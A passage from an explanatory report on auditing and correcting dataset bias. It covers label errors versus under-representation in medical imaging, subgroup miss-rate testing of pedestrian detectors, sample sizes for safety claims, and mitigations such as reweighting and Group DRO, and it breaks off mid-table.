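A strong proxy does little harm by itself. Sex was almost perfectly predictable from the NIH X-rays, yet the gap before any flipping was 0.01. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), another chest X-ray study, the attribute that was easiest to predict from the model's internal features had the smallest performance gap:

| Attribute | AUC for predicting it | Gap in precision-recall score (points) |
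|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| Age | 0.82 | 4.1 |
| Race | 0.77 | 8.7 |

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* that biased labels push groups further apart inside the network. Measuring proxies through a trained model's features can therefore overstate how much the images reveal about group membership. To avoid this, an auditor should train a separate model to predict the attribute directly from the images.

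### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues turn these findings into three measures that an auditor can calculate without known correct labels. Together the measures form a *Data Bias Profile*.

*Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's share. The NIH X-rays are 54% male and 46% female, a difference of 0.08. The skin photographs are 86% lighter skin and 14% very dark skin, a difference of 0.72.

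*Separation difference* is a warning sign of label bias. An auditor trains an ordinary model on part of the data and checks how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones in the rest. Suppose its AUC is 0.90 among men and 0.84 among women, a difference of 0.06. Suppose also that it ranks a sick man above a healthy woman 92% of the time, but a sick woman above a healthy man only 82%, a difference of 0.10. The separation difference is the average of these two differences, 0.08.

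The third measure is the proxy AUC from the first table. It accounts for combinations of features, which correlations between single features and the attribute would miss.

When Ceccon and colleagues added the biases one at a time, the matching measure rose and the other two changed little in nearly all settings. The main exception was the reoffending data, where the separation difference barely responded to flipped labels. The profile also helped indicate which treatment might work. Deleting the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness in the data on income by marital status, where proxies were strong, but hardly changed it in the employment data, where they were weak.

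Ceccon and colleagues call the profile preliminary and set no thresholds for acceptable values. The separation difference is the hardest to interpret because it also rises when one group is harder to classify. A comparison of day and night images would probably give a high value even if every label were correct. An auditor can use the separation difference to decide where to check labels first, but must check them to find out whether they are wrong.

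### Experiments in which under-representation did harm

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues provide the best-known evidence on the other side in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases while varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Every NIH training set contained the same number of images, so the results did not depend on the total amount of data. When one sex made up only 25% of the training data, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Networks trained on the balanced set also performed as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex.

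The two teams' X-ray results disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ceccon and colleagues used the same NIH collection as Larrazabal and colleagues, and also found a significantly wider gap when women were left out of the training data. Larrazabal and colleagues did not add label errors, so their experiment cannot show which bias is worse.

Later work confirms that the sex mix matters but explains only part of the difference. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the X-ray experiment with one image per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred. For several diseases, the models were more accurate for one sex whatever the mix. For collapsed lungs, they were more accurate for men in the NIH data and for women in CheXpert, a collection from another hospital. Cropping out the breasts, which can obscure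 the lungs, did not close the gap. The gap for collapsed lungs was large only when the models were tested on NIH images, even if they had trained on CheXpert. Much of it therefore seems to come from the NIH test data, where Weng and colleagues found signs of frequent label errors.

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, tried seven mixes of men and women in the training images. Their basic model did clearly worse on women when men supplied 95% or all of the images, but about equally well on both sexes when men supplied only 5%. By contrast, patients aged 50 or under always had the best results, even when they made up only 5% of the training data. The study used five random splits and no significance tests, so small differences in its results mean little.

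*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that chest X-ray models do worse on younger and older patients, who are under-represented in the training data. Under-representation may be the cause, but observing finished models isn't enough to establish that, since the skin experiment shows that a model can do worse on a group even when it has plenty of examples from that group.

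### When numbers matter

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer the most convincing explanation of these mixed results. They argue that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents that group differently from the others. They illustrate this with a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, so a network trained on red digits also works on green ones, but a network trained only on digits below five does badly on higher digits because its training data didn't include their shapes.

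The researchers then varied the mix of groups in datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments while keeping the total number of examples constant. Whether the training X-rays came from older or younger patients made no difference to accuracy on older patients. But a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on images from that source. Neither a group's rarity in earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on that group reliably predicted whether more examples would help.

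The measure that did predict it was total variation distance, which is 0 if the model represents two groups identically and 1 if their representations do not overlap. Alloula and colleagues compare only examples with the same label. If the distance is at most ε and developers retrain only the network's last layer, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The guarantee is loose, since even the distance of only 0.17 between low and high digits would allow a change of at least 34 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that groups further apart in the network were consistently more sensitive to their share of the data. Differences in how an image was taken, such as the X-ray view, generally separated the groups more than sex or ethnicity did. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the views or procedures raised the groups' average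 accuracy by two to three points, while balancing sex or race had little effect.

Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the training data affected the model's error measure up to ten times more when they trained whole networks than when they retrained only the last layer. An experiment that retrains only the last layer could therefore make a shortage of data from one group look harmless.

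Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Larrazabal and colleagues used AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. If 20% of a group's positive labels are randomly flipped to negative, an ideal model would learn probabilities for that group that are 0.8 times what they would have been. The ranking within the group stays the same, so its AUC need not change, but more of its sick patients fall below a fixed threshold. An audit that reports only each group's AUC can therefore miss the main harm of label bias.

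### What an auditor can take from this

The number of training examples from a group is, on its own, weak evidence of how well a model will perform for that group. The model may perform well for a group with few examples if that group resembles the rest of the data, and badly for a well-represented group if the group's labels are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers with little well-labelled data from a disadvantaged group to reserve it for testing, and they warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

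The number of cases in the test data matters. With 100 sick women in a test set, a true positive rate of 44% has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is as large as the drop seen after all women were removed from the NIH training data.

The results from income and reoffending tables carry over only partly to pedestrian detection. The finding on label bias probably carries over, because a labeller who overlooks a pedestrian turns a positive example into background, much like a flipped label. A network can also easily tell night from day, so errors in night-time labels are likely to harm night-time detection in particular. But image labels can also be wrong in ways that flipping whole labels does not imitate, such as boxes that are consistently too loose. Parikh and colleagues point out that errors in outlining objects cluster at the edges, and that low light can affect where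 people draw those edges.

The small effect of removing a group is much less likely to carry over to images. A column for years of education means the same thing for every person in a table, whereas a pedestrian in headlights looks very different from one in sunlight. In the experiment by George and colleagues described earlier, training on 4,000 night images closed roughly half of the performance gap between day and night.

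It is harder to predict whether more training images of children would help detectors find them. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) gives two possible reasons why detectors miss children more often than adults: children are rarer in the data, and they are smaller and move in more varied ways. Developers could separate these explanations by training the same detector on sets with different shares of children and testing each version on the same images. If the miss rate for children hardly changed, collecting more pictures of them would be a poor use of the budget, and the developers could work on the labels or the camera's resolution instead.

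## Testing the trained model on subgroups: the case of pedestrian detection

A dataset audit can show how many of the labelled pedestrians are children, but to find out how often a detector misses children, testers have to run the detector on new images and score each subgroup separately. Such testing completes the audit because it measures the combined effect of gaps in the data, wrong labels and the network's design, including effects nobody thought to look for. Few street datasets record pedestrians' age, sex, skin tone or posture, so the researchers who ran these tests on pedestrian detectors first had to add such labels.

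### Miss rate, equal opportunity difference and Cohen's h

If a detector finds TP members of a subgroup and overlooks FN, its miss rate for that subgroup is

MR = FN / (TP + FN)

A pedestrian usually counts as found if the detector's box overlaps the labeller's box by at least 50%. The overlap is the area both boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together.

The equal opportunity difference (EOD) compares two subgroups:

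EOD = MR of the subgroup − MR of the comparison group

This difference is the gap in true positive rate from the previous section with its sign reversed. Some researchers subtract the other way round, so a negative value can mean different things in different papers. The difference does not include false alarms, because a litter bin mistaken for a pedestrian cannot be assigned to an age or sex group.

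An EOD of five percentage points can describe very different situations. Suppose detector A misses 1% of adults and 6% of children, while detector B misses 45% of adults and 50% of children. Cohen's *h* separates the two cases by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%:

*h* = 2 arcsin √MR₁ − 2 arcsin √MR₂

For detector A, *h* is 2 × (0.247 − 0.100) ≈ 0.29, and for detector B, 2 × (0.785 − 0.735) ≈ 0.10. Detector A has the larger disparity, since it misses children six times as often as adults, but detector B is far more dangerous to everyone. A report therefore needs to give the miss rates as well as either measure of the gap.

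*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) uses *h* because, unlike statistical significance, it does not grow with sample size, and the paper's sample has nearly 200,000 pedestrians. By a common convention, an *h* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but these thresholds come from behavioural research and are unrelated to acceptable risk.

### Children and adults

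In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of demographic groups. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, which was filmed in American cities. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians by age and sex, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so the results apply to the easier cases. The age labels cover 19,524 adults and 591 children.

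On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. The first four detectors in the table are general-purpose, and the other four were designed for pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap by day (points) | Gap at night (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 13% | 42% | 30 | 37 |
| RetinaNet | 14% | 44% | 29 | 43 |
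| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 26% | 21 | 26 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5% | 27% | 21 | 27 |
| ALFNet | 37% | 53% | 23 | 18 |
| CSP | 38% | 50% | 18 | 13 |
| MGAN | 34% | 47% | 16 | 19 |
| PRNet | 45% | 61% | 22 | 20 |

A developer who chose the detector with the smallest gap would pick CSP, which misses half of the children. Cascade R-CNN has a much larger gap (*h* = 0.63, against 0.26 for CSP) but misses only about a quarter of the children. Martim Brandão found a similar case in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, which compared 33 older detectors. The best detector missed children almost twice as often as adults but still found more children than the runner-up.

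The gap between children and adults appeared for every detector on every dataset and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations. The eight detectors were tested on the same 591 children, so the 32 results are not independent, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. In Brandão's study, detectors missed children about 1.3 times as often as adults on average, though only 7% of the 589 people in the images were children.

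At night the average miss rate for children rose from 41% to 63%. Li and colleagues also report that the gap between children and adults widened, from 22.45 to 25.48 points. The evidence for this second finding is much weaker, because the published percentages imply that only 71 of the children appeared in night images, which gives their miss rate a standard error of nearly six points. For three of the detectors, the gap narrowed at night, but only because they missed most adults too. ALFNet's miss rate for children rose from 49% to 83%. The results for rain appear to be based on only 20 children.

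The sample included enough men and women to make the comparison by sex more reliable. During the day, the detectors missed 17% of men and 17% of women. At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Li and colleagues link this difference to low brightness and contrast. Differences in clothing or height might also contribute.

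### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

The early version of the same study reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. King's College London, one of the universities involved, gave the figure as "just over 7.5%" in its press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). In the later version, detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often on average, at 30.15% compared with 29.71% for dark-skinned pedestrians, a difference of 0.44 points.

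The results for dry weather, which both versions break down by detector, show where the difference went:

| Detector | Dark skin, early version | Dark skin, later version | Light skin, early version | Light skin, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 33.7% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| RetinaNet | 33.2% | 3.8% | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Average of the other six | 33.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Two detectors accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the original gap in dry weather. Their miss rates for dark-skinned people then fell by about 30 percentage points, while those of the other six hardly changed. YOLOX's miss rate for adults in general also fell, from 28% to 10%. The most likely explanation seems to be a fault in how the researchers first ran or scored those two detectors, although there isn't enough information in the tables to confirm it. Averaging over eight detectors hid the anomaly,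 but checking each one separately would have given reason to rerun those two before publishing.

The new average also hides a difference between types of detector. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by two to four percentage points, while three of the pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly more often. At night, the detectors in the later version missed light-skinned people about three percentage points more often than dark-skinned people, although the press release warns that the bias against dark-skinned pedestrians grows in poor light.

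The skin-tone labels came from Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). Three online workers classified each large, clearly visible person in the BDD100K training images as having lighter or darker skin, and the researchers kept the labels on which at least two workers agreed. The researchers labelled the smaller validation set themselves and used it for their main results. They measured average precision, the kind of score in the stop-sign example, here out of 100. When a box had to overlap the label by 75%, eight detectors averaged 67.1 for lighter skin and 55.9 for darker skin. With the usual 50% overlap, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors apparently found people of both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around those with darker skin. That would matter for a car that uses the box to estimate distance, though much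 less than failing to detect the person.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledged how uncertain this was. Their validation set had 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, so by their calculation the scores could be off by about 8 points for the lighter-skinned group and 17 for the darker-skinned group. Confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. They found the gap across many models and training settings, which is somewhat reassuring, but they tested all those models on much the same people.

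Secondhand accounts have distorted this study too. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite it as finding 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light, but the 2.8-point difference is for all hours combined. At night, the darker-skinned group scored higher, on a sample of 15 people.

### Small people, small boxes

Detectors do badly on small figures, and children look smaller than adults at the same distance. The height of a person in an image is proportional to real height divided by distance, so a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have smaller bounding boxes. This makes size a plausible cause of the age gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap size explains.

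Size alone could produce a large gap. Imagine a detector that misses 40% of people in small boxes and 10% of people in large ones, whatever their age. If 40% of adults and 80% of children have small boxes, then

adults: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

children: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%

The gap between children and adults is 12 points, even though the detector treats a child and an adult of the same pixel height identically. To separate the effect of size from other causes, testers can sort the bounding boxes into narrow height bands and compare children with adults within each band. Li and colleagues and Brandão both excluded the smallest boxes, but that is not enough, because children are still smaller than adults in the remaining boxes.

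If the gap disappears at equal pixel height, a sharper camera, a longer lens or a network that processes the image at full resolution will probably help more than adding pictures of children. If a gap remains, the cause may be that children are rare in the training data or move in more varied ways, and more examples might close it.

Braking requirements are set in metres, so a car that must detect pedestrians at 50 metres must detect short ones at that distance too. A comparison at equal pixel height compares nearby children with more distant adults, so it can show no gap even if the car detects every child too late. The safety case therefore needs the miss rate for children at each distance, without correction for size. The corrected figure belongs in the developers' analysis of causes.

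When a physical limit makes some pedestrians harder to detect, the remedy may be to restrict how the car drives. *Zeus* (2020) describes a self-driving car that won a university competition. In one trial, the car detected a child-sized dummy only within 15 metres because of the dummy's size and position on the road. The team lowered the target speed for the whole challenge to 3 metres per second, at which the car takes five seconds to cover 15 metres.

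### Posture and hidden legs

Attributes other than age and skin tone can also affect detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a version of EuroCity Persons in which labellers had marked 17 points on each body, such as knees, elbows and eyes, and recorded which of them were hidden. Software worked out each person's posture from these points. For instance, it classed the legs as parallel if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together. This gave the researchers labels for 194,909 pedestrians over 60 pixels tall, with no new manual work except random checks.

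They tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of the general-purpose YOLOv12. These are the average differences when the detectors discarded any box with a confidence below 0.25:

| Higher miss rate | Compared with | Difference (points) | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel legs | Legs apart or knees bent | 6.8 | 0.16 |
| Straight elbows | Bent elbows | 4.9 | 0.12 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 | 0.15 |
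| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 | 0.07 |

The posture effects are small by the usual convention for *h*, but some affect pedestrians at particular risk. A pedestrian seen from the side is often crossing in front of the car, and one with parallel legs may be waiting at the kerb. Rarity doesn't explain the elbow result, because about three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows.

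Hidden body parts mattered much more. The miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average when a lower-body joint was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. For a hidden ankle, *h* was about 0.55. The difference isn't due to the ankle alone, since a parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides the knees too. But safety engineers are familiar with this situation, in which a person steps out from behind a car with only the head and shoulders visible.

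Khoshkdahan and colleagues then repeated the whole analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the total. Every difference stayed in the same direction, and the average posture gaps changed by less than 1.5 points, so people who appear small in the images do not account for the posture results. The age comparison still needs a similar check, ideally with more than one cut-off, because people above 110 pixels still vary widely in size.

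The gaps also depend on how confident the detector must be before it reports a person. For YOLOv12-X, the difference between parallel and other legs rose from 4.6 points when every box counted to 15.7 points when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. Testers should measure subgroups at the confidence threshold the car will use.

Additional training can narrow some gaps between subgroups while widening others. After the researchers trained the small version of YOLOv12 further on CityPersons, its gaps for legs and elbows shrank, and the paper concludes that this training reduced most of the biases. But the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points at the 0.25 threshold.

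### Resemblance to the detectors in real cars

Carmakers do not publish their detectors, and according to Georgia Tech, this is why Wilson and colleagues could not examine the industry's models or training data. Jie Zhang, who worked on the study by Li and colleagues, told King's College London that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. This is an informed opinion, not the result of a survey of vehicles.

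The YOLO models are probably the closest match to what a car would use, because they process an image in a single pass and so are fast enough for a moving car. But YOLOX had one of the largest age gaps, and the two general-purpose versions of YOLOv12 had larger gaps than average for parallel legs and hidden ankles. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN are slower because they first propose regions and then classify them. The specialised pedestrian detectors missed at least a third of unobstructed adults in the test by Li and colleagues, which makes them unusable in a car as they stand. Most of the detectors Brandão tested predate modern neural networks.

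A production car also tracks people from frame to frame and may have radar or lidar (a laser scanner), so its miss rates could be far lower than any in these tables. Only a test of that car can show whether its gaps between subgroups are smaller too.

### How many children a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a car misses fewer than 1% of children. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a miss would be 0.99*ⁿ*. This drops below 5% at *n* = 299, so about 300 encounters without a miss support the claim with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed limit, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

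The minimum is 299 encounters with no misses. If the plan allows for one miss, the test needs 473 encounters. The developer has to choose between the two plans before testing. Otherwise, they might be tempted to keep extending a failed test until it passed. A small test can also fail a good system. A car whose true miss rate for children is 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time.

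The calculation requires independent examples. Video frames are not independent, for the same reason as the 12 images of one No Entry sign in Pai's example: a detector that misses a child in one frame will probably miss the same child in the next. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of frames per child and ρ is the correlation between results for the same child, from 0 to 1. If 300 frames show ten children for 30 frames each, they are equivalent to about 19 independent examples when ρ = 0.5 and to ten when ρ = 1.

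It is simpler to count each encounter once and call it a miss if the car fails to detect the child in time to stop. This also fits the hazard better. As Brandão points out, a car sees the same pedestrian in many images as it approaches, so it may detect someone it missed at first. Even separate encounters can be too alike to treat as independent. Three hundred children outside one school on one grey morning share the same light and street, and perhaps the same uniform, so the sample has to be spread over places and days. The significance tests in the study by Li and colleagues treat every pedestrian as independent, although the images averaged more than three pedestrians each, so some of the borderline results are probably less certain than they appear.

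Ordinary driving is an impractical way to test rare subgroups. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a test car would have to encounter about 300,000 pedestrians to meet 300 wheelchair users. Testing every combination is infeasible, because the 16,856 cells of the earlier road-sign example would require about five million examples. Testing more subgroups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If a car misses exactly 1% of pedestrians in each of 20 subgroups, the chance that at least one subgroup passes the 299-encounter test is about 64%. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 600 encounters per subgroup.

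Testers have to choose a few subgroups from the hazard analysis and collect examples of them, using staged crossings, dummies or purpose-built datasets. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) presents one such dataset, with 1,646 bounding boxes around children and 942 around people with disabilities. But its median image is only 600 by 408 pixels, so it is a poor substitute for recordings from the car's own camera.

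When a developer cannot get more examples, it can still make a weaker claim. If the model detects the children in all of 71 independent encounters at night, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 4.1%. If that rate is too high for the speed at which the car drives after dark, the car has to drive more slowly or stay off those roads.

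## Correcting a biased dataset

Suppose a developer has 10,000 street images for training a pedestrian detector, and an audit produces these counts:

| | Pedestrians | No pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3,800 | 5,200 | 9,000 |
| Night | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The dataset contains few images of pedestrians at night. Pedestrians also appear in only 20% of the night images, compared with 42% of the day images, so a detector trained on the dataset may need stronger evidence to report a person in the dark. Developers can change the images, the labels, the weight of each image or the training objective, but removing the correlation between lighting and pedestrians does not necessarily add examples of pedestrians at night.

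### New images, better labels and removal

Filming more pedestrians at night can treat both problems and adds real information about how people look in the dark, but it is expensive. Only one night image in five shows a pedestrian, so a crew that films at random needs about 4,000 more night images to find another 800 with pedestrians. Crews can save time by filming outside stations and bars, but the new images will then mostly show lit streets. If the crew uses a new camera only for pedestrians at night, the detector can learn to recognise the camera instead of the person, so the crew should also use it to film empty streets and daytime scenes. Night images will still be darker than daytime ones, so part of the gap between day and night will remain.

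If the existing labels are wrong, developers should correct them before collecting more data, because adding badly labelled data can do more harm than having too little. Correcting the test labels can make a detector look worse even though it has not changed. Suppose a detector misses 90 of 900 labelled pedestrians, and relabelling adds another 100 pedestrians, 50 of whom the detector missed. Its measured miss rate rises from 10% to 14%. Developers therefore have to score the old and new detectors against the same corrected labels.

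Letting a model fill in labels is quick but risky. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) simulates lenders that learn only whether the applicants they approve repay. One strategy labelled rejected applicants with the model's own predictions and retrained on them. After ten rounds of one simulation, 26.8% of the people in its training data were defaulters, compared with 22.0% of the population. Yet this strategy had the highest accuracy and recall of the seven Scarone compared, ahead of one that knew every applicant's true outcome. A car maker that relabels images with its own detector could get similarly misleading scores.

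Removing data takes the least effort but is rarely enough on its own. Deleting a sensitive attribute leaves other features that correlate with it, and deleting suspicious records can discard rare but correct examples. Developers often get better results by removing the correlation between a cue and the label than by removing the cue. For example, they can balance an X-ray dataset so that the images from each hospital have the same disease rate.

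### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling changes how often each group appears in training. The developer could make the four groups in the table equal by discarding images (undersampling), but this would leave 200 images in each group and lose 92% of the dataset. Repeating images instead (oversampling) would show the detector each night pedestrian image 26 times as often as each daytime image of an empty street, and it might memorise those 200 images. The developer must split the data into training and test sets before copying anything, or copies of the same image can end up in both.

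Reweighting keeps every image but multiplies its error by a weight during training. To break the link between darkness and empty streets, the weight for night pedestrians is

P(night) × P(pedestrian) ÷ P(both) = 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.02 = 2.0

The other groups follow in the same way:

| Group | Images | Calculation | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, pedestrian | 200 | 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.02 | 2.00 | 400 |
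| Night, no pedestrian | 800 | 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.08 | 0.75 | 600 |
| Day, pedestrian | 3,800 | 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.38 | 0.95 | 3,600 |
| Day, no pedestrian | 5,200 | 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 0.52 | 1.04 | 5,400 |

Pedestrians now make up 40% of the weighted total both by day and at night. Night as a whole still counts for 10%, so a developer who wants it to count for more needs a further adjustment.

Doubling the weight of the 200 night pedestrians adds no new examples. If 30% of them wear dark clothes, that figure estimates the share on the road with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or 3.2 percentage points. Four hundred independent images would reduce the error to 2.3 points, but counting each of the 200 twice leaves it at 3.2. If none of the 200 people uses a wheelchair, the weighted data still contain no wheelchair users. Weighting also doubles the weight of any wrong labels among the 200.

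Large weights also make training noisier. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show that the part of the error due to chance grows in proportion to

λ²/*n*₁ + (1 − λ)²/*n*₀

where λ is the total weight of the rare group, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of examples in the rare and common groups. With 1,000 night images and 9,000 day images, raising the weight of night from 10% to 20% increases this term by 11%, and raising it to 30% increases it by 44%. If night makes up 30% of real driving, the weight with the lowest expected average error therefore lies somewhere between 10% and 30%. Developers can find it by trying several values on validation data. The proof covers simpler models than neural networks, and it aims at the average error. A developer who cares most about deaths at night may reasonably weight night above its real share.

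*Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) describes the same trade-off and reports that optimising the weights significantly improved existing methods on image and text benchmarks. Reweighting can still have little effect on large networks, because once a network fits every training example almost perfectly, the errors that the weights multiply are close to zero.

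Discarding, repeating and reweighting data all aim at the same proportions, but they can produce quite different models. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared them on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and Waterbirds, in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The choice of method greatly changed accuracy in the worst group but barely changed average accuracy, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss a bad choice. Discarding data can be the better option. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves this for a simple classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. If extreme values are common, a large group supplies more of them and shifts the boundary in its favor.

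### Uniform Bias

Weights do not tell a developer how many real images to collect. Scarone, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, offer a measure and an algorithm for that purpose. The measure is

Uniform Bias = 1 − (share of the group with a label ÷ share of the whole dataset with that label)

In their example, a company hires 200 of 600 applicants, including 40 of the 150 women. At the overall rate of one in three, it would have hired 50 women, so the Uniform Bias is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. For night pedestrians in the street dataset, it is 1 − 20%/40% = 0.5, so half of the expected examples are missing. The weight of 2.0 in the previous calculation is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5).

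Uniform Bias depends on the size of the group. Scarone and colleagues consider datasets of 1,000 members in which one group succeeds 20% of the time and the other 80%. The Uniform Bias for the disadvantaged group is 0.75 if it has 5 members and 0.015 if it has 995. They count this sensitivity as an advantage over the ratio of the two rates, which is the same in both cases. But a group that makes up nearly the whole dataset will always be close to the overall average, however badly it does compared with the other group, so Uniform Bias is better read as the share of examples missing than as a measure of disparity.

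The correction algorithm adds records until every group has the same mix of labels as the original dataset:

1. For each group, find the label of which it holds the largest share. Night has 5% of all the pedestrian images and 13% of the empty ones, so the label is "no pedestrian".
2. Keep that count and work out how many examples of the other label would restore the overall proportions. For night, 800 × 4,000/6,000 is about 533 pedestrian images, or 333 more than the dataset has.
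3. Repeat for the other groups. Day already has 3,800 pedestrian images, which call for 5,700 empty ones, or 500 more.

The developer needs 833 new images to bring pedestrians to 40% of the day, night and overall totals. Adding only 385 images of pedestrians at night would also equalise the day and night shares, at 42%. The larger addition keeps the overall share at 40%, which matters only if the model's probabilities depend on that share.

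Rounding greatly reduces the number of records that must be added to correct a dataset's bias. For COMPAS, a dataset of 60,798 risk scores given to US offenders, an exact solution in whole records needs 182,394 additions. The rounded version needs 11,621 and leaves a negligible bias.

Scarone's later work also allows deletions. In a table of 48,842 people's incomes, non-white women had 70% fewer high earners than expected. Bringing every group within 5% of the target took 4,201 new records, or 1,599 if the algorithm also deleted 1,059 records of high-earning men. But when Scarone told the program to make a table of credit card clients as small as possible, it cut the table to as few as 24 records and accuracy collapsed. Setting a minimum count for each group and label prevents this.

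The method lets experts set a different target rate for each group, because equal rates are sometimes wrong. If a disease really is more common in old people, a model trained on a dataset with equal rates learns something false. The evidence that correction preserves accuracy is limited. Scarone and colleagues trained six kinds of model on three datasets and found no significant loss of accuracy, and an improvement on COMPAS. However, they split each corrected dataset into training and test parts, so they apparently tested the models on corrected data rather than on the original population. They also leave the effect on each group's performance to future work.

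### Training for the worst-off group

When a developer cannot get better data, another option is to change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average error, in which each group counts according to its share of the data. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group does worst. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, it prepares for the least favourable mix of groups that the model could meet in use. In symbols, it looks for the model *f* that achieves

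min over *f* of [ max over groups *g* of *L*(*f*, *g*) ]

where *L*(*f*, *g*) is the model's average loss on group *g*. If detector A misses 4% of pedestrians by day and 11% at night, and detector B misses 6% and 8%, a dataset with 10% of its pedestrians at night favours A on average (4.7% against 6.2%). Judged by its worst group, B is better.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. It can also focus training on a group that no model can handle. If most people in dense fog are invisible to the camera, the detector's error on that group stays the highest whatever it learns, and training keeps prioritizing that group at the expense of everyone else.

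Group DRO can help a great deal when ordinary training performs very poorly on some groups. On income data, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 0.08 with ordinary training to 0.56 with Group DRO and 0.61 with the paper's own variant. But the ordinary model's average accuracy was only 0.55. About 76% of people in such income data earn $50,000 or less, so a model could score about 0.76 by predicting a low income for everyone. Either the average gives small groups as much weight as large ones, or the ordinary model was a weak baseline.

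Specialised methods have a smaller advantage when compared with stronger baselines. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing data by discarding or reweighting examples matched the best specialised methods of the time, trained faster and had no extra settings to adjust. Knowing which group each example belonged to mattered more for choosing between finished models than for training them.

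Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. They tuned every method separately on seven image datasets and considered both groups' results when choosing the ordinary model. The table gives the worse-off group's score, as AUC × 100 for the two skin datasets and as percent accuracy for the rest. "Random alteration" is RandAugment, which randomly changes the training images, for example by rotating them or altering their contrast.

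| Dataset and groups | Ordinary | Resampling | Group DRO | Random alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, by sex | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
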